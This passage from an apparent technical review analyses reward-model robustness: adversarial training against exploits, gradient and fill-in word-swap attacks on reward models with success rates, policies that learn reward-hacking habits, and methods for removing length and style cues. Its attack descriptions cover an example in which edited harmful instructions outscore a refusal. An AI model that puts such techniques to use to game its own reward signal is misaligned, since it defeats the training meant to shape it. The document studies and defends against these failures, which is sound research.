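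The repair may also have been weaker than one would expect from 15,000 pairs. Adv-RM uses only pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, but in the counselling experiment the original model already gave the preferred response a high score. If the responses with bad habits were spread evenly over all scores, only about one pair in eight would contradict the original model's ranking. The true share is probably higher, since the policy learned these habits because they raised its reward. Even so, many of the pairs may have agreed with the model's existing ranking, which would help explain why accuracy did not change and why the effect on exploitation was limited.

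The unchanged accuracy is also hard to interpret because the new model had about 50% more training data than the old one. If adding 15,000 ordinary comparisons instead would have raised accuracy, then adding the exploits caused a small loss relative to that alternative. Baldo and colleagues did not train a control model on the extra ordinary comparisons, and they do not give the size of the test set.

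### A free gain or a narrow repair

A narrow repair should leave accuracy unchanged, because the added pairs mostly train the reward model on kinds of responses that ordinary test sets lack. If the new training affects only the exploits it targets, every other exploit will still work. A broader change, such as giving less weight to length in general, would alter the scores of ordinary responses and probably raise or lower accuracy.

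A narrow repair can still delay overoptimization, which would reconcile Adv-RM's longer stable training with the renewed exploitation in the counselling experiment. Suppose that a reward model has ten separate flaws, each of which appears in one response out of 1,000. Best-of-n then has an even chance of encountering a flaw at n = 69. Repairing seven of the flaws raises that number to n = 231, but stronger optimization will still find the other three. This is only an analogy, because training steps are not the same as samples, but it shows how a repair could triple the safe period and still leave the reward model exploitable.

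Similarly, when Adv-RM's attack stopped working at the end of the second round, this showed only that one kind of search, with a fixed budget, found nothing more. It is weak evidence about flaws that both reward models share. Retraining can also create new flaws. Exploits seldom transferred between reward models in Bukharin and colleagues' tests, and REFORM found failures involving other languages in a Qwen reward model but not in a Mistral one. If many exploits arise by chance in a particular model, each retrained model will have some of its own.

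*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a comparable pattern in simulated systems of rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards. A language model searched for loopholes, and each round added patches against the ones it had found. The model kept finding new loopholes through all 100 rounds. Many patches addressed an exploit's wording rather than its mechanism, so later exploits complied with the patch but worked the same way. Unlike a written rule, a reward model can generalize from the examples it is retrained on, but REFORM's test on familiar kinds of alteration and the recurring habits in counselling suggest that this generalization is limited.

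Some evidence suggests that Adv-RM's repair was broader than this. It delayed the decline of ordinary policies, which are not trained to find gibberish or missing punctuation, so training on crude failures must have helped against milder ones. The method may have made the reward model score unfamiliar responses more conservatively in general. That would reduce exploitability with no measured loss of accuracy, but it would also explain why too much of the same data made policies worse.

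Repeating the repair until few exploits remain would take a lot of compute. Each round of Adv-RM takes 224 GPU-hours, as much as an ordinary run of reward-model and policy training at the same scale, and gains were minimal after the second round. Each round also adds adversarial pairs, and Bukharin and colleagues found that too many lower the quality of the policy. More varied exploits might raise the number of pairs that can be added before quality drops. None of the three groups measured preference accuracy as the amount of adversarial data grew, which is where a tradeoff would be most likely to appear. Tamber and colleagues come closer by training on small text edits at several strengths.

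## Raising the strength of adversarial training step by step

Tamber and colleagues trained reward models at several strengths of adversarial training and measured their accuracy, their resistance to attack and the quality of the policies trained with them. Accuracy hardly changed, resistance to most attacks improved, and the policies were slightly better. However, the experiment mostly covers strengths that do not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary preferences, so it provides little evidence about stronger adversarial training.

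### Five ways to alter a response

The reward models started from two language models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They learned from two public collections of preference pairs, HelpSteer3 and a set of about 80,000 pairs from the company Skywork AI. Tamber and colleagues hardened them with five kinds of altered text:

- Random edits garble characters and delete, repeat or move words.
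- Gradient-chosen swaps, a technique called HotFlip, use the reward model's own gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would change its score most.
- Embedding perturbations add small numbers to the embeddings, as FreeLB does.
- For inserted sentences, a language model works a random, unrelated sentence into the response.
- For paraphrases, a language model rewrites the response and keeps its meaning, tone and style.

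The basic idea is to add a term to the ordinary loss:

loss = preference loss + w · penalty for altered texts that outscore their originals

The weight w sets the strength, except for embedding perturbations, where the strength is the largest permitted change, ε. Each method had three strengths, and the highest weight for random edits was 4,096 times the lowest. A combined version used every method except paraphrasing.

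This penalty should reduce accuracy only a little, because people rarely prefer a response with garbled words or an irrelevant sentence in it. A reward model that agreed perfectly with people would therefore incur almost no penalty. The penalty in reWordBench is stricter, because it pushes a response and its paraphrase towards the same score even when people would rate them differently.

### Accuracy at medium and high strength

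The table compares the ordinary reward models with the combined versions. Development loss is the preference loss, without the penalty, on held-out pairs from the training collections. On most RewardBench 2 prompts, a reward model must score one preferred response above three rejected ones, so guessing gives about 25%. PPE is a collection of real human preferences between pairs of responses, so guessing gives 50%.

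| Reward model | Training | Development loss | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 0.184 | 65.3% | 61.3% |
| | Combined, medium | 0.177 | 65.1% | 60.7% |
| | Combined, high | 0.182 | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| 8B | Ordinary | 0.157 | 70.3% | 63.4% |
| | Combined, medium | 0.154 | 71.4% | 64.2% |
| | Combined, high | 0.158 | 70.3% | 63.9% |

The 3B model's score on RewardBench 2 fell at each step, by 0.9 points in total, but its score on PPE did not decline steadily. The 8B model gained 1.1 points on RewardBench 2 at medium strength and lost them at high strength. Its PPE score stayed above the ordinary model's at both strengths.

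The full set of 17 hardened 3B models, covering all the single methods and both combinations, gives a better idea of the noise. Their scores range from 64.3% to 67.3% on RewardBench 2 (standard deviation 0.8 points) and from 60.6% to 61.6% on PPE (standard deviation 0.3 points). The averages are 65.1% and 61.1%, both 0.2 points below the ordinary model. There is only one ordinary 3B model to compare them with. If its scores vary as much between training runs, the comparison could miss an average change of up to about 1.7 points on RewardBench 2 or 0.6 on PPE.

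So hardening probably neither raised nor lowered accuracy much on average. According to the paper's abstract, combined training can also improve task performance. That claim better fits the paper's experiments applying the same methods to search models. Combined training raised the average ranking score from 57.0 to 57.7 out of 100 for retrievers, which search a large collection for relevant passages, and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers, which put a short list of passages in order. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is less clear for reward models.

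### Lower loss without higher accuracy

All 15 single-method versions of the 3B model had development losses between 0.171 and 0.182, lower than the ordinary model's. But a model can lower its loss without ordering more pairs correctly, so these versions may not be better at predicting preferences.

The Bradley–Terry loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a reward model misorders 10% of pairs and the two scores in every pair differ by four points, its average loss is 0.42. Halving all of its scores reduces the loss to 0.33 and leaves the accuracy at 90%. Adversarial training may have had a similar effect here by making the models less confident.

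Across the 18 versions of the 3B model, including the ordinary one, the correlation between development loss and average benchmark accuracy is about +0.24. Models with a lower loss therefore tended to be slightly less accurate, but with 18 models the true correlation could easily be zero. The model with the lowest loss, 0.171, was trained on paraphrases and scored 0.7 points below the ordinary model on RewardBench 2 and 0.6 points below it on PPE.

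### The choice of strengths

Tamber and colleagues chose the strengths of the single methods so that the development loss stayed below the ordinary model's. This is a sensible rule for a developer, but it excludes most of the strengths at which accuracy would fall, which partly explains why these results show no tradeoff. The TRADES experiments on images, by contrast, included weights beyond the point where accuracy began to fall.

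Some results suggest that the limit was close. With random edits, the 3B model's loss went from 0.176 at the lowest weight to 0.174 and then to 0.182 as the weight increased, just under the ordinary model's 0.184. The high-strength 8B model, which reused strengths tuned on the 3B model, was the only reward model in the experiment with a higher loss than its ordinary counterpart, and the difference was only 0.001.

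The weights for paraphrases also suggest that weights above the tested range would harm ordinary prediction. The highest tested was about 0.002, compared with 32 for random edits. If the rule set both maximums, a penalty on paraphrases starts to do harm at a far lower weight than a penalty on random edits, which would fit the loss of accuracy in reWordBench. This evidence is weak, because the same weight can have a different effect in each method.

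Some of the retrievers went past the limit. With the strongest embedding perturbations, one retriever's development loss was 0.883, compared with 0.879 for the ordinary version. Its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 51.6 to 42.5, but its average over 12 datasets rose from 57.0 to 57.3 because most of the other scores went up. A benchmark average could similarly hide a reward model's weakness on one kind of prompt.

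The comparison is fair to the ordinary model in two other respects. Tamber and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and reused it for the hardened versions. They also selected adversarial training strengths by development loss rather than benchmark score, which avoids the inflated accuracies that can arise when developers pick checkpoints on the test set, as with Adv-RM.

### Attacks on the 3B model

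The attacks used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 that every model in the comparison had answered correctly. For each prompt, the attacker edited the three rejected responses until they outscored the preferred one. At each of up to 512 steps, the search kept the 16 most successful versions and tried 16 variants of each.

The attacker used random edits, gradient-chosen swaps and fill-in swaps. None of the training methods targeted fill-in swaps, in which a language model trained to fill in blanks suggests replacement words that fit the context, so the text stays more readable. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeded if the response's score went up.

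The table gives attack success rates for the 3B model, with each single method at its highest strength and the combination at medium strength.

| Training | Random edits | Gradient-chosen swaps | Fill-in swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 29.7% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 1.97% |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 30.3% | 42.0% | 89.7% | 1.04% |
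| Embedding perturbations | 85.7% | 91.3% | 97.3% | 4.01% |
| Inserted sentences | 84.7% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 0.02% |
| Paraphrases | 92.3% | 96.0% | 98.7% | 2.40% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Combined training made the attacks slower and less successful. The average number of steps rose from 98 to 276 for random edits and from 94 to 272 for gradient-chosen swaps. Fill-in swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, but they took 83 steps on average, up from 49.

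The size of the search explains much of this. The penalty is meant to make every edit lower the score, which would stop an attacker who edits step by step. But the attacker tries 256 variants at each step. If each independently has just a 1% chance of raising the score, at least one will raise it 92% of the time. To stall the search, the penalty has to make such edits extremely rare.

Some of the successful fill-in swaps may not be errors. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to build a generator of racial slurs. The preferred response is a refusal, and the rejected response gives instructions. After 195 swaps, the instructions score higher than the refusal. But their closing steps now include checking that the tool cannot increase harm, and they end with a statement that such content is illegal. The edited response is still worse than a refusal, but it is arguably better than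 the original. Swaps that change the meaning can also change the correct score, so even a perfect reward model would change its score after some of them.

A smaller search would have made the defences look much better. Tamber and colleagues tested retrievers with an attack that made random edits for up to 128 steps, keeping 8 versions and trying 8 variants of each. It succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary retriever and 9% against a strongly hardened one. With the full budget, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78%.

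### Protection that does not transfer

Training against one kind of edit often protected the 3B model against other edits. The version trained on gradient-chosen swaps resisted random edits about as well as the version trained on random edits. But training on random edits barely changed how often inserted sentences succeeded. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack, while gradient-chosen swaps still succeeded against that version 93% of the time.

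Tamber and colleagues also tested whether stronger adversarial training gave more protection. For each prompt, they computed a rank correlation between training strength and the model's robustness, which is 1 if every increase in strength helps. For training on random edits, the correlation was 0.92 against random edits and 0.67 against fill-in swaps. It was only −0.17 against inserted sentences, where a negative number means fewer successful attacks. For training on embedding perturbations, it was 0.07, so raising the strength did little to increase protection. Embedding perturbations take little compute and are common in work on language-model robustness, but they were among the weaker defences in this comparison.

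Paraphrases gave almost no protection against any attack, so Tamber and colleagues left them out of the combination. But their weights were very low and the attacks contained no paraphrases, so this result doesn't contradict reWordBench, where training on paraphrases improved accuracy on several kinds of altered pairs.

An ordinary reward model's 2.33% rate for inserted sentences matters, even though it is lower than the other figures, because a policy gets many attempts. If each insertion had an independent 2.33% chance of raising the score, at least one of 100 insertions would raise it about 90% of the time. At a rate of 0.03%, that chance falls to 3%. The successes are probably concentrated in a few responses, which would make the true chances lower.

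Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found the same limit on transfer in text classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, they trained classifiers against an attack that adds ten optimized tokens to the end of a text. The training also protected the classifiers against a weaker attack that adds tokens in the same place. When the attacker put the tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the attacker put them at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during training, as in Tamber's experiments.

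Howe and colleagues also found that when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than twice as much computation as before. Larger models narrowed the attacker's advantage but did not remove it.

### Policies trained on the 8B models

The policy experiment is the best test of exploitability, because policies don't usually exploit a reward model by garbling words. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write short stories, and by the end almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. None of the attacks on the 3B model resembles this kind of exploit.

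Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against the ordinary, medium-strength and high-strength 8B reward models. They used each reward model's scores for the starting model's responses to put the rewards on a common scale. They also tried two KL penalty coefficients. The judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the policies.

| Reward models behind the two policies | KL coefficient | First policy wins | Tie | Second policy wins |
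|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and ordinary | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| Medium and ordinary | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| Medium and high | 0.01 | 45.6% | 11.0% | 43.4% |
| | 0.02 | 42.1% | 14.7% | 43.2% |

Both hardened models led to better policies than the ordinary one. All four differences are statistically significant but small, with average advantages of 0.07 to 0.10 on the judge's scale from −2 to 2. The differences between medium and high strength are not significant.

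The medium-strength reward model was also more accurate than the ordinary one on both benchmarks, so its policies may be better simply because it ranks responses better. The high-strength model is more informative because its policies were as good as the medium model's, even though its development loss was slightly worse than the ordinary model's, its RewardBench 2 score was the same and its PPE score was only half a point higher. Tamber and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness has benefits that accuracy on fixed test sets doesn't measure.

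Policies trained with the hardened reward models were better and also drifted less from the starting model. The KL divergence per token tended to be highest with the ordinary reward model and lowest with the high-strength one. This would be expected if part of the ordinary policy's drift came from learning exploits.

The ordinary policy may not have reached the stage where exploitation lowers quality. With the ordinary reward model, the policy beat the starting model on 55.5% of prompts with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and on 52.5% with 0.02. If the policy had already passed its peak, the stronger penalty should have improved the result by keeping the policy closer to the starting model. The ordinary run was probably still improving when training stopped after one pass through the prompts. If so, the experiment shows that hardening helped under moderate optimization, but not how long the hardened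 reward models would resist exploitation in a longer run.

Tamber and colleagues attacked the 3B reward models but used the 8B ones for the policy comparison, so they did not directly measure how well the 8B models resist edits.

### Skywork reward models at three sizes

Tamber and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models are automatically harder to attack. If so, developers could collect more data or train larger models instead of hardening them. The tests used three public reward models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, had no adversarial training. The accuracies in the table come from the Skywork paper, and the attack success rates come from Tamber and colleagues' tests.

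| Size | RewardBench 2 | PPE | Random edits | Gradient-chosen swaps | Fill-in swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 64.3% | 66.6% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3B | 74.7% | 69.1% | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8B | 84.1% | 77.3% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

Larger models were more accurate on both benchmarks, but they were not consistently harder to attack. The 3B model was the hardest to attack with edits. The 8B model scored almost 20 points higher than the 1B model on RewardBench 2, but it was about as easy to attack, and inserted sentences raised the scores it gave four times as often.

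The edit attacks made 300 attempts on each model, so sampling error can't explain the 27-point gap between the 3B and 8B models under random edits. But there is only one model of each size, and the 8B model started from an earlier version of Llama than the other two. The 3B model's advantage may therefore be specific to one training run. Howe and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern in classifiers without adversarial training. Among their Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help somewhat on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, but not clearly on its helpfulness comparisons.

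These results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policies can be optimized further against larger reward models before quality falls. They measured ordinary optimization, where responses remain fairly natural, while these attacks can produce almost any string of text.

The 3B Skywork model also shows that accuracy and resistance can rise together. It started from the same language model as Tamber's ordinary 3B reward model, which scored 65.3% on RewardBench 2 and 61.3% on PPE. The Skywork model scored 9.4 and 7.8 points higher, and random edits succeeded against it 57% of the time, compared with 93% for the ordinary model and 63% for the combined hardened model. Part of the improvement may come from wider gaps between its scores for good and bad responses, since a rejected response then needs a larger score increase to overtake a good one. The 8B model was trained on the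 same data and was even more accurate, but it was not as resistant, so a developer can't rely on data alone to provide both.

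## Removing length and style cues that people partly prefer

Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models against garbled words and irrelevant sentences, which almost nobody wants in a response. But people tend to choose responses that are longer, have more formatting or agree with the user, and policies exploit these cues. A reward model that ignores them should therefore agree with raters less often, even if it tracks quality better.

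*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length was the feature most strongly associated with a high score in the ratings it analysed. For a given prompt and language model, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, and lists and headings were associated with another 1.93 points. But when two responses came from the same model, these features, together with others such as relevance and refusals, identified the preferred one in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. The link between length and preference also varies between datasets. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes, preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so a reward model would lose little there by ignoring length.

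### Three reasons a cue can predict a choice

- People may like the cue itself. A reader who wants to skim may choose a list over a paragraph with the same content. A reward model that ignores lists then becomes less accurate and also worse at measuring what people want.
- The cue may accompany quality. Thorough answers tend to be long, so length predicts choices even if nobody cares about length. Ignoring it reduces accuracy only if the reward model can't recognize thoroughness directly.
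- Raters may be mistaken. They may take a long, confident answer for a correct one. A reward model that ignores length and confidence then disagrees with them because it is right.

Ordinary preference data can't distinguish these three cases because the labels look the same in each. An experimenter has to vary the cue and keep the content fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. Four reward models strongly favoured lists but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people evidently liked lists too. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

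The training data suggest why the reward models favour jargon. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. Jargon slightly predicted their choices, probably because it accompanied something else they liked, and the reward models learned to favour jargon itself.

Length is harder to classify. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer, and in 300 of these comparisons the lawyers chose it 70.3% of the time. After the model rewrote the weaker document to be longer than the better one, the better document won only 43.7% of the same 300 comparisons. If the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, length accounted for about two-thirds of the better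 document's original advantage. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, so the experiment can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

A preference for length or style is more likely to be an error when an independent measure of quality contradicts people's choices. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), preferred answers were systematically longer, but answers that won more often tended to score worse on the safety-critical parts of a grading rubric.

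### Ignoring length and forcing a zero correlation

A developer can stop a reward model from using length as a cue, or can go further and make its scores uncorrelated with length. The stricter method also removes credit for any real quality that tends to come with length.

Suppose that differences in quality and length follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.4, and that raters always choose the better response. Suppose also that the reward model's estimate of quality contains as much noise as signal. Its accuracy is then

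- 76.4% if it combines this estimate with length in the best way
- 75.0% if it uses the estimate alone
- 71.3% if it subtracts enough for length to make the correlation zero

As a reward model's estimate of quality improves, ignoring length stops reducing its accuracy, but forcing its scores to have zero correlation with length still does. With a perfect estimate, a model that ignores length is 100% accurate, while one with the zero-correlation constraint is 86.9% accurate.

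### ODIN's separate score for length

An early attempt to remove length came from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*. Their reward model computes two scores from the same hidden state, one for quality and one for length, and learns to predict preferences from the sum. The loss is

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length) + |w_Q · w_L|

where w_Q and w_L are the lists of weights that produce the two scores. The two correlation terms push information about length out of the quality score and into the length score. The last term keeps the two sets of weights from pointing in similar directions. After training, developers discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

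The table shows accuracy on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the last term | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Full ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

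The split lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.9 points, which is surprisingly little given that always picking the longer response would score 66%.

Full ODIN's small net change combines a loss of 4.4 points on pairs where raters chose the longer response with a gain of 6.1 points on pairs where they chose the shorter one. It would have gained almost a point on a test with equal numbers of each kind of pair, and would have broken even on a test where raters chose the longer response in 58% of pairs.

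ODIN also removed less of the preference for length than its correlations suggest. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the figures in the table imply that the quality score still favoured the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the raters. A likely reason is that the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. Scores can be unrelated to length across prompts and still rise with length within each one. This would also explain why accuracy fell so little.

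Eight college students then compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths and preferred the policies trained with ODIN. The instructions they received listed efficiency and brevity among the criteria, so the study's design partly settled in advance how much length should count.

### Pairing responses with unrelated prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to remove every cue that doesn't depend on the prompt, without naming the cues in advance. Their method adds training pairs that include responses borrowed from other examples in the training data. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and labels two borrowed responses as a tie.

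If preferred responses often contain bold headings, headings predict the label in ordinary data. RRM adds pairs in which one of these responses is reused for an unrelated prompt and labeled as the rejected response. Headings then appear in rejected responses too, so a reward model can't predict the added labels from them and has to learn whether the response fits the prompt. In the original 700,000 pairs, the preferred response was longer about 60% of the time. Lengths were much more balanced in the final set of 2.4 million, which included an added pair only if the ordinary reward model had predicted its label poorly.

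Liu and colleagues argue that training on these pairs completely removes the effect of such cues. This claim is too strong, because the original pairs remain in the training set and a flexible reward model could learn to check relevance first, then choose the longer of two relevant responses. The method also treats clear writing as an artifact, because a clear response is clear whatever the prompt. Labeling two irrelevant responses as a tie trains the model to ignore which one is clearer.

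On RewardBench, RRM raised the average score of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 80.61% to 84.15%, but two of the four sections fell.

| RewardBench section | Ordinary | RRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% | −1.26 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% | +14.03 |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% | +5.36 |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% | −3.96 |
| Average of the sections | 80.61% | 84.15% | +3.54 |

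The drop on Chat amounts to four or five pairs and could be due to chance. The drop on Reasoning is about four times its standard error, so it is probably a real loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect maths and code less, which could explain the lack of a gain but not a loss. The format of RewardBench's maths pairs may explain the loss better. Wu and colleagues found that correct and wrong solutions in those pairs present their final answers differently, so a model that relies less on format loses a useful clue.

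The gain is also less general than it looks from the average, which gives Chat Hard the same weight as Reasoning even though Reasoning has three times as many pairs. If every pair counts equally, accuracy rises by only about 1.4 points. Roughly half of the Chat Hard pairs compare a correct response with a good response to a different prompt or instruction. RRM trains on such mismatches, so much of its gain may come from detecting irrelevant answers rather than ignoring style.

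Another test used a cue with no value. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then inserted the phrase at random into new responses and applied best-of-n. The ordinary reward model selected responses with the phrase more often than RRM did.

### Win rates with and without length control

The same paper gives policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with and without the correction for length. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Some of the policies were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of their own responses that the reward model had ranked.

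| Reward model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2.2, which is within the noise for a benchmark of 805 prompts. ODIN raised the length-controlled rate by 15 points and lowered the raw rate by 4. Whether ODIN improved the policy therefore depends on whether the judge's preference for longer responses should count. RRM's best-of-64 result is easier to interpret, because the selected responses were 41% shorter and still won more often on both measures.

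Removing the ties from RRM's training data changed the DPO win rates by less than a point, so most of the effect came from pairing relevant responses with irrelevant ones. The later *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ties and adds pairs that differ in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, so that the reward model stays sensitive to it.

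### HARVE on RM-Bench's hard pairs

HARVE removes selected directions from the weights of a reward model's final layer. Liu and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of responses. In the legal and professional pairs, both responses have about the same length and structure, but one has a defect, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat. Before HARVE was applied, the eight reward models preferred the sound response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs.

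The general benchmark was RM-Bench, but only its hard pairs, in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Before | After | Largest fall in one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B | 56.9% | 62.0% | Code, −7.0 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 59.6% | 59.5% | Safety (answering), −5.5 |
| GRM, 3B | 53.0% | 56.6% | Maths, −7.4 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 69.4% | 70.9% | Code, −1.3 |
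| RM-Mistral, 7B | 44.4% | 65.1% | None |
| FsfairX, 8B | 50.5% | 54.4% | None |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 54.7% | 61.2% | None |
| InternLM2, 20B | 62.7% | 63.8% | Maths, −0.9 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench, but the results for the eight models average 5.3 points, about half of which comes from RM-Mistral.

These gains don't show that overall accuracy was maintained, because losses on easy pairs could cancel them, as happened with Hong and colleagues' batch term. Liu and colleagues didn't report results on easy or normal pairs, and they chose the strength of each edit partly by its effect on RM-Bench.

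Another of their experiments removed style more directly, by estimating a general style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest sound responses and removing only that direction. Accuracy on types of flaw that HARVE didn't target rose by an average of 0.1 points across the eight models, but fell by 11.2 points in the smaller InternLM2 model. That model also lost 15.4 points on the targeted types. Some reward models evidently use the same direction for style and quality, so an edit can't remove one without the other.

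### RewardExplainer's counterexamples

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first looks for the cues that a particular reward model favours. A language model proposes explanations for why one response outscored another, such as "uses more formal language". Another language model adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If both scores move as predicted, the explanation counts as confirmed.

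This process found six suspicious cues from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral: padding, polished language, repetition of the user's details, unnecessary breadth, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. To reduce their influence, He and colleagues inserted one of these cues into the rejected response of an ordinary preference pair and left the preferred response unchanged. They fine-tuned three reward models on such pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on the same number of ordinary pairs.

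| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, 8B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| | JudgeBench | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

General accuracy, measured on JudgeBench, fell by 1.3 points for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork-V2 and rose by 1.7 for FsfairX. The average change was zero, and JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, so none of these changes is clearly different from chance. The control accounts for more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench for all three models, which suggests that much of the improvement came from extra training data of any kind.

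JudgeBench pairs correct responses with incorrect ones, so it doesn't measure agreement with people on open-ended requests. If counterexamples made a reward model ignore a tone or layout that people like, JudgeBench would probably not reveal it.

It is also hard to decide which of these cues are superficial. He and colleagues treat added statements of uncertainty as suspicious, while RewardHackBench treats the removal of words like "likely" and "generally" as a flaw. Both can be right, because an invented confidence range is misleading and a justified caveat is useful. A reward model has to use the content to distinguish them.

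### Steering and correction with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each nonzero number tends to stand for a recognizable concept. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this method to pairs of responses in which a small change reverses a reward model's choice. Some changes are paraphrases, while others add a sentence to each response, such as a warning in the better one and "This response is helpful and safe for general users" in the worse one.

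The paper compares two remedies. Steering suppresses the numbers that are unusually high in altered responses. Residual correction adds a learned adjustment to the original score, with a penalty for changing the scores of unaltered responses.

Steering reduced general accuracy on RewardBench 2. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 87.0% to between 80.4% and 81.4%, depending on the data and the type of change, and a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%. The drops were almost the same whichever features the researchers suppressed, so the autoencoder itself may be the cause. Steering replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which can lose information unrelated to the suppressed features.

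After residual correction, the two models had preference accuracies of 86.4% to 87.5% and 82.6% to 84.3%, a loss of at most 0.6 points. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correction restored the right choice in 81% and 95% of pairs with added sentences, but in only 21% and 33% of paraphrased pairs.

The correction also reversed 4% to 7% of these two models' correct choices on unaltered pairs from the same dataset. This test included only pairs that the original model had ordered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. If a reward model is right on 70% of all pairs and a correction reverses 6% of its correct choices, the model loses 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. The correction would have to fix 14% of the model's errors to make up for that loss. The paper doesn't report how many errors the correction fixed.

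### When raters themselves favour a cue

If raters choose the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, a developer has to decide whether the reward model should also favor the longer one.

There is a good case for letting a reward model reward length and style. People are usually the best judges of what is useful to them, and length and layout affect how easy an answer is to use. For most open-ended requests, nobody has a better measure of quality than people's choices, so a developer who calls a cue superficial may only be replacing the users' taste with their own. The evidence also gives some reason for caution about removing these cues. People preferred lists even when the content was the same, and length affected ratings more when the prompt was long, as one would expect if people want fuller answers to more detailed questions.

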